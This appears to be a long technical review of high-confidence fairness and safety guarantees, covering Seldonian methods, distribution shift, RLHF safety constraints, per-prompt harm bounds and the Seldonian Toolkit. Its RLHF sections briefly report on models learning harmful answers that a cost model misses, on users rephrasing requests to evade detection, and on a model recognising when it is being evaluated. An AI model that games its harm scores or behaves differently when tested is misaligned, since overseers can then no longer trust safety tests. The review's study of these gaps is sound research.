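Two groups have repeated the work, with mixed results. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, confirmed that the fairness guarantee held but could not verify that Shifty achieved it without reducing accuracy. The original experiments used different classifiers and search methods for Shifty and the methods it was compared with, which makes their accuracy hard to compare. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) also tried a new data set and a different type of classifier. In the notes to their code, which share the original paper's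 title, *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, they report that Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate than other fairness methods. They found too little evidence that more data reduces the number of NSF answers.

### A less favorable comparison

In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (September 2026), Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon compared methods and found a much larger loss of accuracy. They trained models on data from 80,000 Californians to predict who has a high income, then tested them in 11 other states. Each method had to keep the gap in the rate of positive predictions between White residents and others within 1 percentage point.

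| Method | Accuracy in other states | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.1% | 12.2 points |
| Fairlearn | 76.0% | 7.9 points |
| Adjusting a trained model's outputs | 75.3% | 4.0 points |
| Taturyan and colleagues' own method | 76.4% | 5.2 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points |

Shifty was the least accurate method, but the only one whose average gap stayed within the limit. In the worst state, its share of positive predictions was 40 points away from the researchers' target. This suggests that it gave nearly everyone the same answer, which keeps the gap small but makes the predictions useless.

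On the COMPAS data, Shifty also kept its unfairness measure low, but its accuracy stayed close to 0.5, no better than random guessing. On the Adult data, its accuracy was up to 30 points below that of the unconstrained model. These figures exclude runs that ended in NSF, which made up as many as half of the runs at some limits.

Some of the limits were very strict for data sets of this size. Suppose the test data contain 1,500 people from each group and a model flags half of each. Student's t then gives a margin of about 3.6 points, so the model can't pass a limit of 1 point even if its observed gap is zero, though a model that flags nobody can. But the limits went up to 15 points, so strictness can't be the whole explanation. The search may have worked badly, or the range of populations may have been too wide.

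Shifty also had little to protect against in the COMPAS and Adult tests, because Taturyan and colleagues changed only the relative sizes of the groups they were comparing. The gap between men's and women's approval rates doesn't depend on how many men and women apply, so any model that was fair before the shift was still fair after it. Shifty is more useful when the groups that change in size differ from the groups being compared, as with age and sex in the lender's case.

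An earlier experiment in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) had a better result on COMPAS. Shifty was given the exact test distribution and selected from models that another fairness method had trained. Its accuracy was about 65%, with a gap of about 3 points in positive predictions. Reweighting the test data therefore doesn't have to greatly reduce accuracy, at least when the user knows the new population and supplies reasonable candidate models.

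### When people within a group change

Shifty does not cover changes within a group. Some fairness definitions are more robust to such changes than others. The earlier lender's model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B. Suppose a local employer closes, and the share of group B who would repay falls from 60% to 40%. If repayers and defaulters each have the same mix of features as before, the model's error rates do not change and it still satisfies equalized odds. But it now approves 48% of group B, and the gap in approval rates doubles from 14 to 28 percentage points.

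*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds still does so after each group's outcome rate changes, while one that satisfies demographic parity usually does not. It also proves that, except in special cases, no useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity exactly both before and after such a change. A lender who has promised similar approval rates across groups should therefore expect to update the model whenever repayment rates change.

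Chen and colleagues take a more general approach. They don't model the cause of the shift. Instead, the user states how far the data for each group could move, and a formula limits the unfairness that could result:

new unfairness ≤ old unfairness + *L* × *B*

*B* is the largest shift the user considers possible, and *L* is the fastest rate at which unfairness can grow as the data shift. With several groups, each adds its own *L* × *B*. In the lender's first example, each additional percentage point of older applicants adds 0.1 points to the gap. If their share rises by 8 points, from 20% to 28%, the gap grows by at most 0.8 points, from 4 to 4.8.

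Choosing *B* is difficult because past records can show how much the population has changed before, but not how much it will change next year.

The same approach can show how long a guarantee will last in an environment that keeps drifting. Suppose a safety test gives an upper bound of 4.2 points on the gap, and the user assumes that the gap can grow by at most 0.4 points a year. A guarantee that the gap is no more than 5 points then holds for two years, but it may fail sooner if the gap grows faster than assumed. Other researchers have trained models to stay fair in changing environments, but *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* notes that two of the main methods require an accurate model of the environment in advance.

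### Effects that arrive later

A decision can look fair at first and still do harm years later. For example, a bank could equalize its approval rates by lending to people who can't afford the repayments, and leave them worse off than a refusal would have. A delayed-impact constraint limits this later harm directly.

In 2022 Aline Weber, Blossom Metevier and colleagues introduced ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), a Seldonian algorithm for such constraints. The user chooses a measure of later well-being, *I*, such as a person's savings rate two years after applying for a loan. The constraint function for group A is

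*g*(θ) = τ − E[*I* | group A]

where τ is the lowest average the user accepts and θ is the new model. Setting τ to the group's average under the old model requires the new model to do no worse. The user can add a similar constraint for each other group.

ELF needs records of the old model's predictions and of what later happened to the people concerned, but it doesn't need a theory of how loans affect savings. It uses importance sampling to estimate the later effects of a new model from these records, then runs the usual safety test.

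This works only if the same prediction has the same later effect whichever model makes it. That would not be true if, for instance, the bank started offering larger loans when it adopted the new model. The suggested choice of τ also has a weakness, because the test treats the old model's average as exact even though it comes from a sample. If the sample average is below the true average, a new model can pass while leaving people slightly worse off.

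Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care. The classifier predicted whether someone would have a full-time job after leaving care. Its later impact had to be at least as good as the old model's for both Black and White youth, with a δ of 10% for each constraint.

ELF never returned a model that broke either constraint in 500 trials for each amount of data. With fewer than 1,000 records it returned no models, but with 4,096 it returned a model in 91% of trials. The other methods, which included Fairlearn and quasi-Seldonian algorithms with ordinary fairness constraints, always broke the constraint for Black youth. With 1,000 records ELF was 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the others, but the difference shrank as the data grew.

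The later impact in this experiment was artificial, however. In the main test, the researchers calculated it as

*I* = 0.9 × prediction + 0.1 × random noise

where the prediction is 1 for "will have a job" and 0 otherwise, and the noise depends on race. A positive prediction therefore always helped, whether or not it was correct. To satisfy the constraints, a model only had to make positive predictions about as often for each race as the old model did. In reality, predicting that someone will find work might cost them financial aid. The experiment shows that the statistics work, but it provides no evidence about real long-term effects.

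Delayed impact also makes distribution shift worse. A bank that measures savings after two years has to learn from decisions that are at least two years old. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since then, and that this assumption may be unreasonable when effects take a long time to appear.

### Unknown later uses

Sometimes whoever prepares the data doesn't know what others will use them for. A credit bureau, for instance, might supply customer data to lenders, insurers and landlords, who each train their own models. Testing one model for fairness wouldn't show whether the others are fair. The bureau can instead convert each record into a representation, a list of numbers that other models use as input, and limit how much the representation reveals about a person's group.

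FRG, a method that Luo, Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, gives this approach a high-confidence guarantee. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, either it returns no representation or no model that uses the representation can have a gap in positive rates above ε. It adds an adversary to the usual split and safety test:

1. Use the candidate data to train a representation that keeps as much useful information as possible and seems likely to pass the test.
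2. On the same data, train the adversary, a model that tries to guess each person's group from the representation.
3. Run the adversary on the safety data and compute a high-confidence upper bound on the gap between the groups in its guesses. The representation passes if the bound is at most ε.

A limit on how well the adversary can guess group membership also limits the unfairness of every later model, because any yes-or-no decision can serve as such a guess. If a lender approves men at a higher rate than women, we can read "approved" as a guess of "man". Suppose the best possible adversary guesses "man" for 54% of men and 46% of women. No model that uses the same representation can then have approval rates for men and women that differ by more than 8 points, because its decisions would be better guesses than the best adversary's.

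*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* describes tests of FRG on three real data sets, each with two or three prediction tasks. FRG consistently kept unfairness within the limit. Each of six competing methods either broke the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately than FRG.

The main weakness is that the proof requires the best possible adversary, while in practice FRG trains only an approximation of it. If an insurer later finds a pattern that the adversary missed, the true gap could exceed ε, and δ doesn't cover that risk. Luo and colleagues considered mathematical bounds that need no adversary but found them too loose to be practical.

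A strict ε also limits how useful the representation can be. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, a perfect prediction of repayment has a gap of 20 points between the groups. With an ε of 8 points, no lender could make that prediction from the representation. The guarantee no longer holds if a lender combines the representation with other information, such as addresses, or uses it for a different population.

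### Monitoring after release

No user can foresee every change. Tampered data can also defeat a safety test, although more robust versions exist. The user therefore needs to keep checking the model after release and should decide in advance what will end the guarantee:

| What to track | When it is available | When the guarantee has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each group among new cases | At once | A share leaves the range used in the test |
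| Rate of positive decisions in each group | At once | The rates show that a limit on them no longer holds |
| Changes to the model, its inputs or how people use it | At once | A change could affect *g*, and nobody has repeated the test |
| Errors and harms in each group | When outcomes arrive | New data show that *g* is above zero |
| Later effects on people | After months or years | The effects fall below the level promised |

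The number of applications is also worth tracking. Chen and colleagues point out that people may respond to a model by changing their behavior or no longer applying. If women stop applying because they expect to be refused, the approval rates may look fairer while the harm grows.

Some problems show up before the outcomes do. In the example of the closed employer, the lender would see group B's approval rate fall from 62% to 48%. If the model's error rates have not changed, the lender can estimate how many people in group B would now repay:

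(0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 40%

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* uses this kind of calculation to estimate unfairness without waiting for new outcomes. The estimate is wrong if the model's input data for repayers and defaulters has also changed, so the lender still has to check actual repayments later.

A new estimate of *g* has a margin of error too. Suppose the limit is a 5-point gap and the lender approves 60% of 1,000 men and 54% of 1,000 women. The observed gap is 6 points, with a margin of about 3.6 points either way, so the true gap could be within the limit or above it. Distinguishing a gap of 6 points from one of 5 would take about 13,000 applicants of each sex. A lender who waits for proof of a violation could leave an unfair model in place for years. A safer policy is to set a date by which new data must confirm that the model is still within the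 limit, and to treat the guarantee as lapsed if they don't.

Frequent checks can cause false alarms. If the gap is exactly at the limit, separate monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of wrongly reporting a violation at least once in a year. The betting-based bounds described earlier allow repeated checks without this increase in false alarms. The user should also look at recent cases separately, since averaging them with older ones can make a change hard to see. A gap of 4 points for nine months and 7 points for the next three averages 4.75 points over the year, which is within the limit.

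When a guarantee lapses, the model may still be safe, but the old test no longer guarantees that it is. The user can go back to the baseline policy, if it is still acceptable under the new conditions, while collecting enough new records for another safety test.

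## Constraints on models trained from human preferences

Someone has to read a language model's answer and decide whether it does harm, because no later outcome shows this the way repayment does for a loan. A model in training produces far more answers than people can read, so the constraint limits scores from a second model that imitates people's judgments.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Language models are usually trained from human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt (the text a user enters) and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well.

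A single preference score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore had workers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

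The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives each answer a harm score *C*. It assumes that the difference between two scores determines how people choose:

Pr(people pick A as more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*C*_A − *C*_B))

If answer A's score is 1 point higher than the other answer's, 73% of people should pick A. The workers also labeled each answer as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. Training uses these labels to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero is meant to separate the two.

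Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a harm score of zero or less. Training could not enforce this for every possible answer, so they limited the average score instead. The algorithm raises the penalty on harm when the average exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Adjusting the penalty this way worked better than any of the seven fixed weights they tried.

After three rounds of training a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of its answers to the evaluation prompts that the workers judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. But Safe RLHF has no δ, so a user can't tell in advance how likely the finished model is to exceed the limit.

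### HC-RLHF step by step

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a safety test. Philip Thomas is one of the authors, and their method, HC-RLHF, has the usual Seldonian structure:

1. Train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm on separate comparisons.
2. Split the prompts into candidate data and safety data.
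3. Train the language model on the candidate prompts to score high on helpfulness, while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost at or below a limit, τ.
4. Have the finished model answer the safety prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper bound on the average cost with Student's t.
5. Return the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

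The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of τ, which is probably a mistake. If τ were −12, the algorithm would pass a model with an average cost of −5.

The pessimistic estimate in step 3 is the average cost plus *K* standard deviations, where

*K* = 4*t*/√*B* + 2*t*/√*n*

*B* is the number of answers in one training step, *n* is the number of safety prompts, and each *t* is the 1 − δ quantile for its sample size. The researchers used 4,000 safety prompts and a δ of 0.1, so *K* is about 1 if *B* counts the 32 answers on one processor, or 0.5 if it counts the 128 on all four. A candidate needs a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations to pass the safety test. The training target is therefore far below the limit, and a candidate that reaches that target will almost certainly pass.

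### How HC-RLHF performed

The researchers trained three small models: Qwen2 (1.5 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, compare answers from models trained with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. The overall comparison used a separate set of prompts on topics such as crime and privacy.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | HC-RLHF loses |
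|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2, overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used 100 prompts each. If the two methods were equally harmless, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 49 to 33 about 10% of the time. The lead in helpfulness is larger and less likely to be due to chance, which is surprising for a method designed to improve safety.

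Another experiment varied the limit, with a single training run of Llama 3.2 for each method at each value. The researchers checked the average cost on a large set of other prompts:

| Limit on average cost (τ) | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within limit | Within limit |
| −4 | Within limit | Within limit |
| −7 | Within limit | Within limit |
| −9 | Over limit | Within limit |
| −12 | Over limit | Within limit |

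Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run per limit can't establish a failure rate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the safety test, because HC-RLHF was trained with a stricter target. Safe RLHF might have met the last two limits if it had been trained with a target equally far below them.

To measure the failure rate, the researchers trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with a τ of 0 and a δ of 0.1. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, 30 successes out of 30 would still happen 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, the result therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, barely less than the 10% that δ allows. This bound also assumes that the trials are independent, but the resampled sets share many prompts.

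Every candidate also passed its safety test. The trials suggest that the pessimistic training works, but they don't show whether the test would detect an unsafe model, because apparently none of the candidates was unsafe.

### What δ covers

Chittepu and colleagues proved that HC-RLHF has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds τ. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable with 4,000 prompts unless a few extreme scores dominate. People who hear that a model is "safe with 90% confidence" may assume a much stronger guarantee than this.

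In HC-RLHF, a cost of zero does not necessarily separate safe answers from harmful ones, though users may assume it does. It roughly does in Safe RLHF because of the safety labels, but HC-RLHF leaves those labels out and trains the cost model only on comparisons, which depend only on differences between scores. Adding 5 points to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, but it would raise a model's average cost from −3 to 2, and the model would then fail at a τ of 0. A user could restore the labels, or require the new model's average cost to be no higher than the old model's, since a shift in all the scores would cancel out.

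A low average cost can hide a few very harmful answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses this by constraining the whole distribution of costs. For every cost level, the share of answers above it should be no larger than under a reference model. In the paper's experiments, the resulting models were less harmful than those from Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

The guarantee also assumes that users will enter the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. A model may also behave differently in use than in the test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

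### When the harm score is wrong

The most serious gap is between the learned score and people's judgments of harm. In Safe RLHF, the cost models matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more harmful in only 70% to 76% of test cases. They were better at distinguishing safe answers from harmful ones, with 85% to 96% accuracy.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that Safe RLHF's cost model largely failed on XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether a system responds to meaning or just to alarming words, as in a harmless question about how to kill a computer process. The paper was promoting its own cost model, which scored above 0.9, but the result is still relevant to HC-RLHF because Chittepu and colleagues trained on the same source of comparisons as Safe RLHF.

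Training can make such errors worse. A language model trained to get low harm scores may learn to write harmful answers that the cost model misses. Chittepu and colleagues describe this effect for reward models, where scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. The safety test can't detect these harmful answers, even with more prompts, because it uses the same cost model as the training.

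A direct solution is to have people judge the answers in the safety test. Suppose they read 200 answers from the finished model and find five harmful. With δ = 0.1, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 4.6%, so the model would meet a limit of 5%. This is far less work than judging every answer during training, and the guarantee would then apply to harm as those people see it.

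Another option is to keep the automatic judge and bound its errors. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives a high-confidence upper bound on how often a judge model is wrong about a particular generator's answers. The bound covers every judge in a chosen class at once, so a developer can pick one after seeing the data. If people supplied the correct labels, the bound would link the judge's score to their judgment. For example, if a judge marks at most 2% of answers as harmful and is wrong about at most 3%, then at most 5% are harmful. This conclusion fails with probability at most the sum of the δs for those two limits.

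The bound holds only if the generator, its settings and the source of its prompts stay the same. HC-RLHF's training changes the generator, so a bound computed beforehand would not apply afterwards. The developer would have to compute the bound on answers from the finished model.

### Guarantees without a fitted score

Some methods avoid fitting a reward or cost model. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) ask people to compare whole interactions and to judge whether individual interactions are harmless. Their algorithms assume a known formula relating people's answers to the underlying amount of harm. If the formula is the logistic curve used above and 73% of people call an interaction harmless, its harm is 1 point below the limit.

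Liu and colleagues proved that their algorithms approach the best permitted policy as training steps and human judgments increase. Users cannot determine from this proof whether a policy trained with a fixed number of steps and judgments is within the limit. The proof is also for policies that store separate numbers for every combination of situation and action, which a language model cannot do.

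*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) does provide a guarantee for the policy that its algorithm, POSTPI, returns. The user chooses an initial policy and a δ and supplies a set of human preferences. The probability that POSTPI returns a policy worse than the initial one is at most δ. The 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues gave a similar guarantee but needed a record of how well each past attempt had gone, whereas POSTPI needs only people's preferences.

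"Worse" here refers to the true reward, which nobody observes, rather than a learned score. This guarantee is stronger than HC-RLHF's, but it assumes that a true reward exists and that people's choices reflect it. If people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, more comparisons will not reveal the mistake. The guarantee is also relative, so a policy can improve on a harmful starting point and still be harmful. If the preferences concern overall quality, a large gain in usefulness could hide an increase in harm.

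Tse and colleagues tested POSTPI in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards, and report that it reliably met its guarantee. These experiments did not involve language models.

### Handing cases to a more cautious model

HC-RLHF requires access to a model's parameters, which companies that buy a model as an online service don't have. Its experiments also used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Methods that leave the model unchanged avoid both problems.

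*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) combines a primary model with a more cautious guardian, which can be another model or a person. The primary model scores every available answer. If the top-scoring answer leads all the others by more than a threshold λ, the system uses it. Otherwise the guardian chooses among the answers within λ of the top score. For example, if λ is 0.25 and the scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the guardian chooses between the first two.

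A larger λ means the guardian is used more often and has more answers to choose from. Conformal risk control uses a few hundred examples to set λ so that the expected loss, compared with always using the guardian's top-ranked answer, stays below a limit α.

One experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The primary model was the cheap GPT-4.1 nano, and the guardian was the larger GPT-4.1.

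| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions sent to the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model only | 56% | $0.03 | 0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62% | $0.19 | 28% |
| α = 0.10 | 77% | $0.41 | 62% |
| α = 0.05 | 81% | $0.52 | 79% |
| Guardian only | 83% | $0.62 | 100% |

At an α of 0.10, accuracy was 3 points higher than when the system randomly chose questions for the guardian at the same cost. At 0.25, it was 1 point lower.

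A second experiment used 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with two answers, where the more helpful answer was also more harmful. The average harm stayed within every limit tested, and for the same amount of harm the system was more helpful than random routing. But the guardian was a rule that read the correct severity labels from the data set, and a real guardian would make mistakes. The limit applies only to loss relative to the guardian, so it doesn't cover those mistakes. In the TruthfulQA experiment, the guardian's own errors on 17% of questions did not count towards α.

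Overman and Bayati describe α as a limit on the long-run frequency of undesirable events. As with conformal risk control in general, the limit holds on average over many calibrations, not for each λ. Their method also needs a list of answers to choose from, and they have tested it only on multiple-choice tasks.

Newer work gives high-probability guarantees for safeguards around models that generate free-form text. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) generates many candidate prompts for a model that screens for malicious content. It uses Clopper–Pearson limits with a Bonferroni correction to discard prompts that might miss too much of that content, then picks the remaining prompt that works best on harmless content. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes either an upper bound on the risk of a whole text-generation setup or a set of setups that all stay below a chosen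 risk. Neither method requires retraining the generator, so in principle both can be used with generators of any size.

### Limits for a single prompt

Limiting the average rate of harmful answers across prompts offers little protection against someone who looks for the prompts that produce them most often. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time overall might do so 10% of the time for one prompt, and a user who finds that prompt can enter it repeatedly.

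In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict how many answers a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They use survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event that may never be observed. Each prompt gets its own lower bound, such as 500 answers. Such bounds are normally guaranteed only on average across prompts. At a 90% level, they would hold for about 90% of prompts, and the other 10% could include the most dangerous.

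*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies one fixed prompt at a time. A tester can generate many answers to the prompt and compute Clopper–Pearson limits on the probability that an answer is harmful. If none of the generated answers is harmful, the lower limit is zero, so the tester can't tell whether harmful answers are rare or impossible.

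Their algorithm finds a better lower bound on the probability of harm by searching for harmful answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The algorithm explores fairly probable openings that produce internal activity in the model similar to that of harmful answers. Once an opening is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the algorithm adds the opening's probability to a running total. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this total, even if the search misses many harmful answers.

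When Llama 3.2 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, the search, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, gave lower bounds of up to 6 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave upper bounds of 4% to 5%. The true probability could be anywhere between the lower and upper bounds. For a similar request to Phi-4, a larger Microsoft model, the upper bound was about 26%, because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 answers.

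These figures also depend on how the tester defines harm. For both requests, the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals, so a refusal that mentioned one would count as harmful, while a dangerous answer that used other names would not.

Showing that a model rarely causes harm requires an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers, and that bound still depends on the number of answers sampled. A lower bound can prove that the model is capable of harm, but not that harm is rare. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless answers for each prompt.

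## Software, use in practice and legal requirements

Users do not have to program a safety test themselves. The Seldonian Toolkit, free software from Philip Thomas's group and its collaborators, runs the split-and-test algorithm for both prediction models and policies. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023), describe its three parts:

- The Engine trains a candidate and runs the safety test.
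- The Experiments library repeats the whole procedure with different amounts of data. It plots how accurate the models are, how often the algorithm returns one, and how often a returned model breaks the limit.
- The interface lets users build constraints from drag-and-drop blocks.

The user supplies the data, a description of the columns, a type of model, and one or more constraints, each with its δ. The Seldonian Toolkit takes one row of numbers per person, with a 0-or-1 column for each group named in a constraint. For policies, each row describes one decision and includes the old policy's probability of choosing that action. The Engine returns either the trained model's parameters or "NSF".

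Hoag and colleagues call δ the "required confidence level", but a user who wants 95% confidence has to enter 0.05. Entering 0.95 by mistake would let the algorithm fail in 95% of runs.

They also mention Hoeffding's inequality as a possible bound, but the loan tutorial uses Student's t and describes its algorithms as quasi-Seldonian. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Coming soon* page lists Hoeffding's inequality as planned for spring 2023, which would make "true Seldonian algorithms" possible, but the toolkit's *Changelog* does not include it among the notable changes since 2022. A team worried about a rare harm should therefore hold out some records and compute a guaranteed bound itself, such as the Clopper–Pearson limit.

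The changelog also lists a fix for a bug that, in some unusual cases, used the wrong number of records to calculate confidence intervals. A proof that an algorithm is safe does not cover coding errors like this, so teams should record which version of the software they used.

New versions were frequent at first. piwheels' *seldonian-experiments*, a package listing, shows 21 releases and one pre-release of the Experiments library between July 2022 and mid-January 2024. Work on the Engine then seems to have slowed. *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*, another package listing, already had version 0.8.11 on January 8, 2024, and this was still the newest release on PyPI's *seldonian engine* page in November. Before relying on the toolkit, a team should look for newer releases and check that it still works with current versions of its dependencies.

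### The loan tutorial from data to result

The Seldonian Toolkit's loan tutorial uses a well-known public set of 1,000 German credit records. Its developers went through these steps:

1. They turned 20 facts about each person, such as savings and employment, into 59 numerical columns.
2. They required the rates of high-risk predictions for men and women to have a ratio of at least 0.9, with a δ of 0.05.
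3. The Engine used 400 records to choose a model. It started from ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and adjusted the model over 1,500 steps.
4. It tested the chosen model on the other 600 records, and the model passed.

The developers then ran the algorithm 750 times, with 50 trials at each of 15 sample sizes from 1 to 1,000 records. None of the models it returned broke the limit, and their accuracy approached that of ordinary logistic regression as the sample size grew. Even with 1,000 records, some runs ended in NSF. Logistic regression and Fairlearn needed less data to return a model, but their models often broke the limit.

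Two of the four Fairlearn settings required a ratio of only 0.01 or 0.1, which is hardly a limit. For a closer match, the developers repeated the comparison with Fairlearn's own definition, which compares men with all applicants instead of with women, and Fairlearn still failed often. That definition is much looser than it looks because only 310 of the records count as women's. Women's rate could be as low as 68% of men's and the ratio would still be 0.9.

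For these experiments, the developers treated the 1,000 records as the entire population and drew every training set from them. This is a fair way to measure the failure rate for a bank whose applicants are exactly like the people in the records, but it can't show whether those people resemble any other applicants.

The tutorial defines the positive rate as the share of people predicted to be high risks, but the software computes it as the average of the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model gives every woman a risk of 35%, half the men a risk of 60% and the other half 10%. Both averages are 35%, so the ratio is 1, which is perfectly fair by this measure. If the bank refuses everyone with a risk above 50%, it refuses half the men and none of the women.

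### The records do not show who is a woman

The most serious problem is that the data do not reliably record sex. The original code list, hosted by the University of Iowa, defines code A92 as "female: divorced/separated/married", and the tutorial counts everyone with that code as a woman. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, explains that single men have the same code, so nobody can recover a person's sex from this column. The safety test worked as designed, but it did not compare men with women, because the tutorial's "women" include an unknown number of single men.

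*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that fairness studies kept mistakenly extracting sex from this column years after the correction, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still does so. The RobinHood loan experiment also compared men and women in German credit records, so it probably has the same flaw.

The records are also from 1973 to 1975, and by design the sample has a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had. Even if the labels were correct, a guarantee based on these records would not apply to today's applicants.

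Labels can also be wrong in the user's own code. In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on facial recognition, the code swaps the columns for men and women, so "M" marks women. The swap is harmless in that example because the constraint treats both sexes alike. But if someone reused the code to limit errors only on women's faces, it would limit errors on men's faces instead.

### How close the methods have come to real use

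| Stage | Published examples |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Insulin doses for simulated patients; online advertising, in a simulator that Adobe researchers built from a company's data; simulated robots |
| Existing records | Students' grades, loans, reoffending, foster care, job counseling, text messages |
| Records from people recruited for the study | RobinHood's tutoring experiment |
| Live trial of a certified model | None |
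| Routine use | None |

In these published cases, researchers chose the constraints and measured the results in simulators or on recorded data. None of the cases shows stakeholders setting the constraint and a certified model then making real decisions.

The text-message study probably came closest to business use. But Cho and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta, ran their algorithm on the records after the trial and did not report a live test of any policy it chose. In the tutoring experiment, people did read the tutorials, but the researchers had assigned them before the algorithm learned anything.

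The Seldonian Toolkit's home page (*Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*) suggests uses such as sepsis treatment and predicting how far a landslide will travel, but names no organization that uses the software for them. The only users Hoag and colleagues mention are six groups of graduate students at the University of Massachusetts. A company could use these methods without publishing anything, and marketing departments have little reason to publish. Nobody has published a failure rate for certified models in practice.

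### What holds adoption back

The most obvious obstacle is the need for data. In an artificial house-price example by Hoag and colleagues, the Engine returned no models until it had about 1,000 records, and its models were less accurate than ordinary linear regression. Yes-or-no decisions can need many more records. If a lender's model marks exactly 30% of men and 30% of women as high risks, and the mix of men and women is the same as in the tutorial, the lender could use Student's t with 600 test records to show only that the ratio between these rates is at least 0.64. To show that it is at least 0.9, the lender would need about 16,000 records in total.

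Because the algorithm can return "No Solution Found" (NSF), a company can't know in advance whether it will have a model by its launch date, whereas ordinary training nearly always produces one. Companies are therefore tempted to loosen the limit or drop the test.

Many organizations also lack the group labels that a fairness constraint requires. They may never have asked for people's race or sex, or may have recorded it in a form as unusable as the German column. Guessing the labels from names or addresses adds errors that δ does not account for.

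It is often unclear who should set the limits. In the house-price example, the requirement comes from "stakeholders (or, perhaps, the law)". The facial recognition example recommends that a team of social scientists, legislators and community members choose the fairness definition. Neither example explains who should choose δ. If nobody takes responsibility for these choices, users will probably keep the values they find in the software. The interface has a ready-made ratio of 0.8, and both the loan and facial recognition examples use a δ of 0.05. These values are reasonable for a demonstration, but a loan applicant could fairly ask why a bank should be allowed a one-in-twenty chance of releasing an unfair model.

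### The EU AI Act

Legal duties could give companies a stronger reason to use these methods. The EU's AI Act places special requirements on high-risk systems, which include many that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on school admissions. Article 9 requires providers (the companies that develop such systems or have them developed) to test the systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to each system's purpose.

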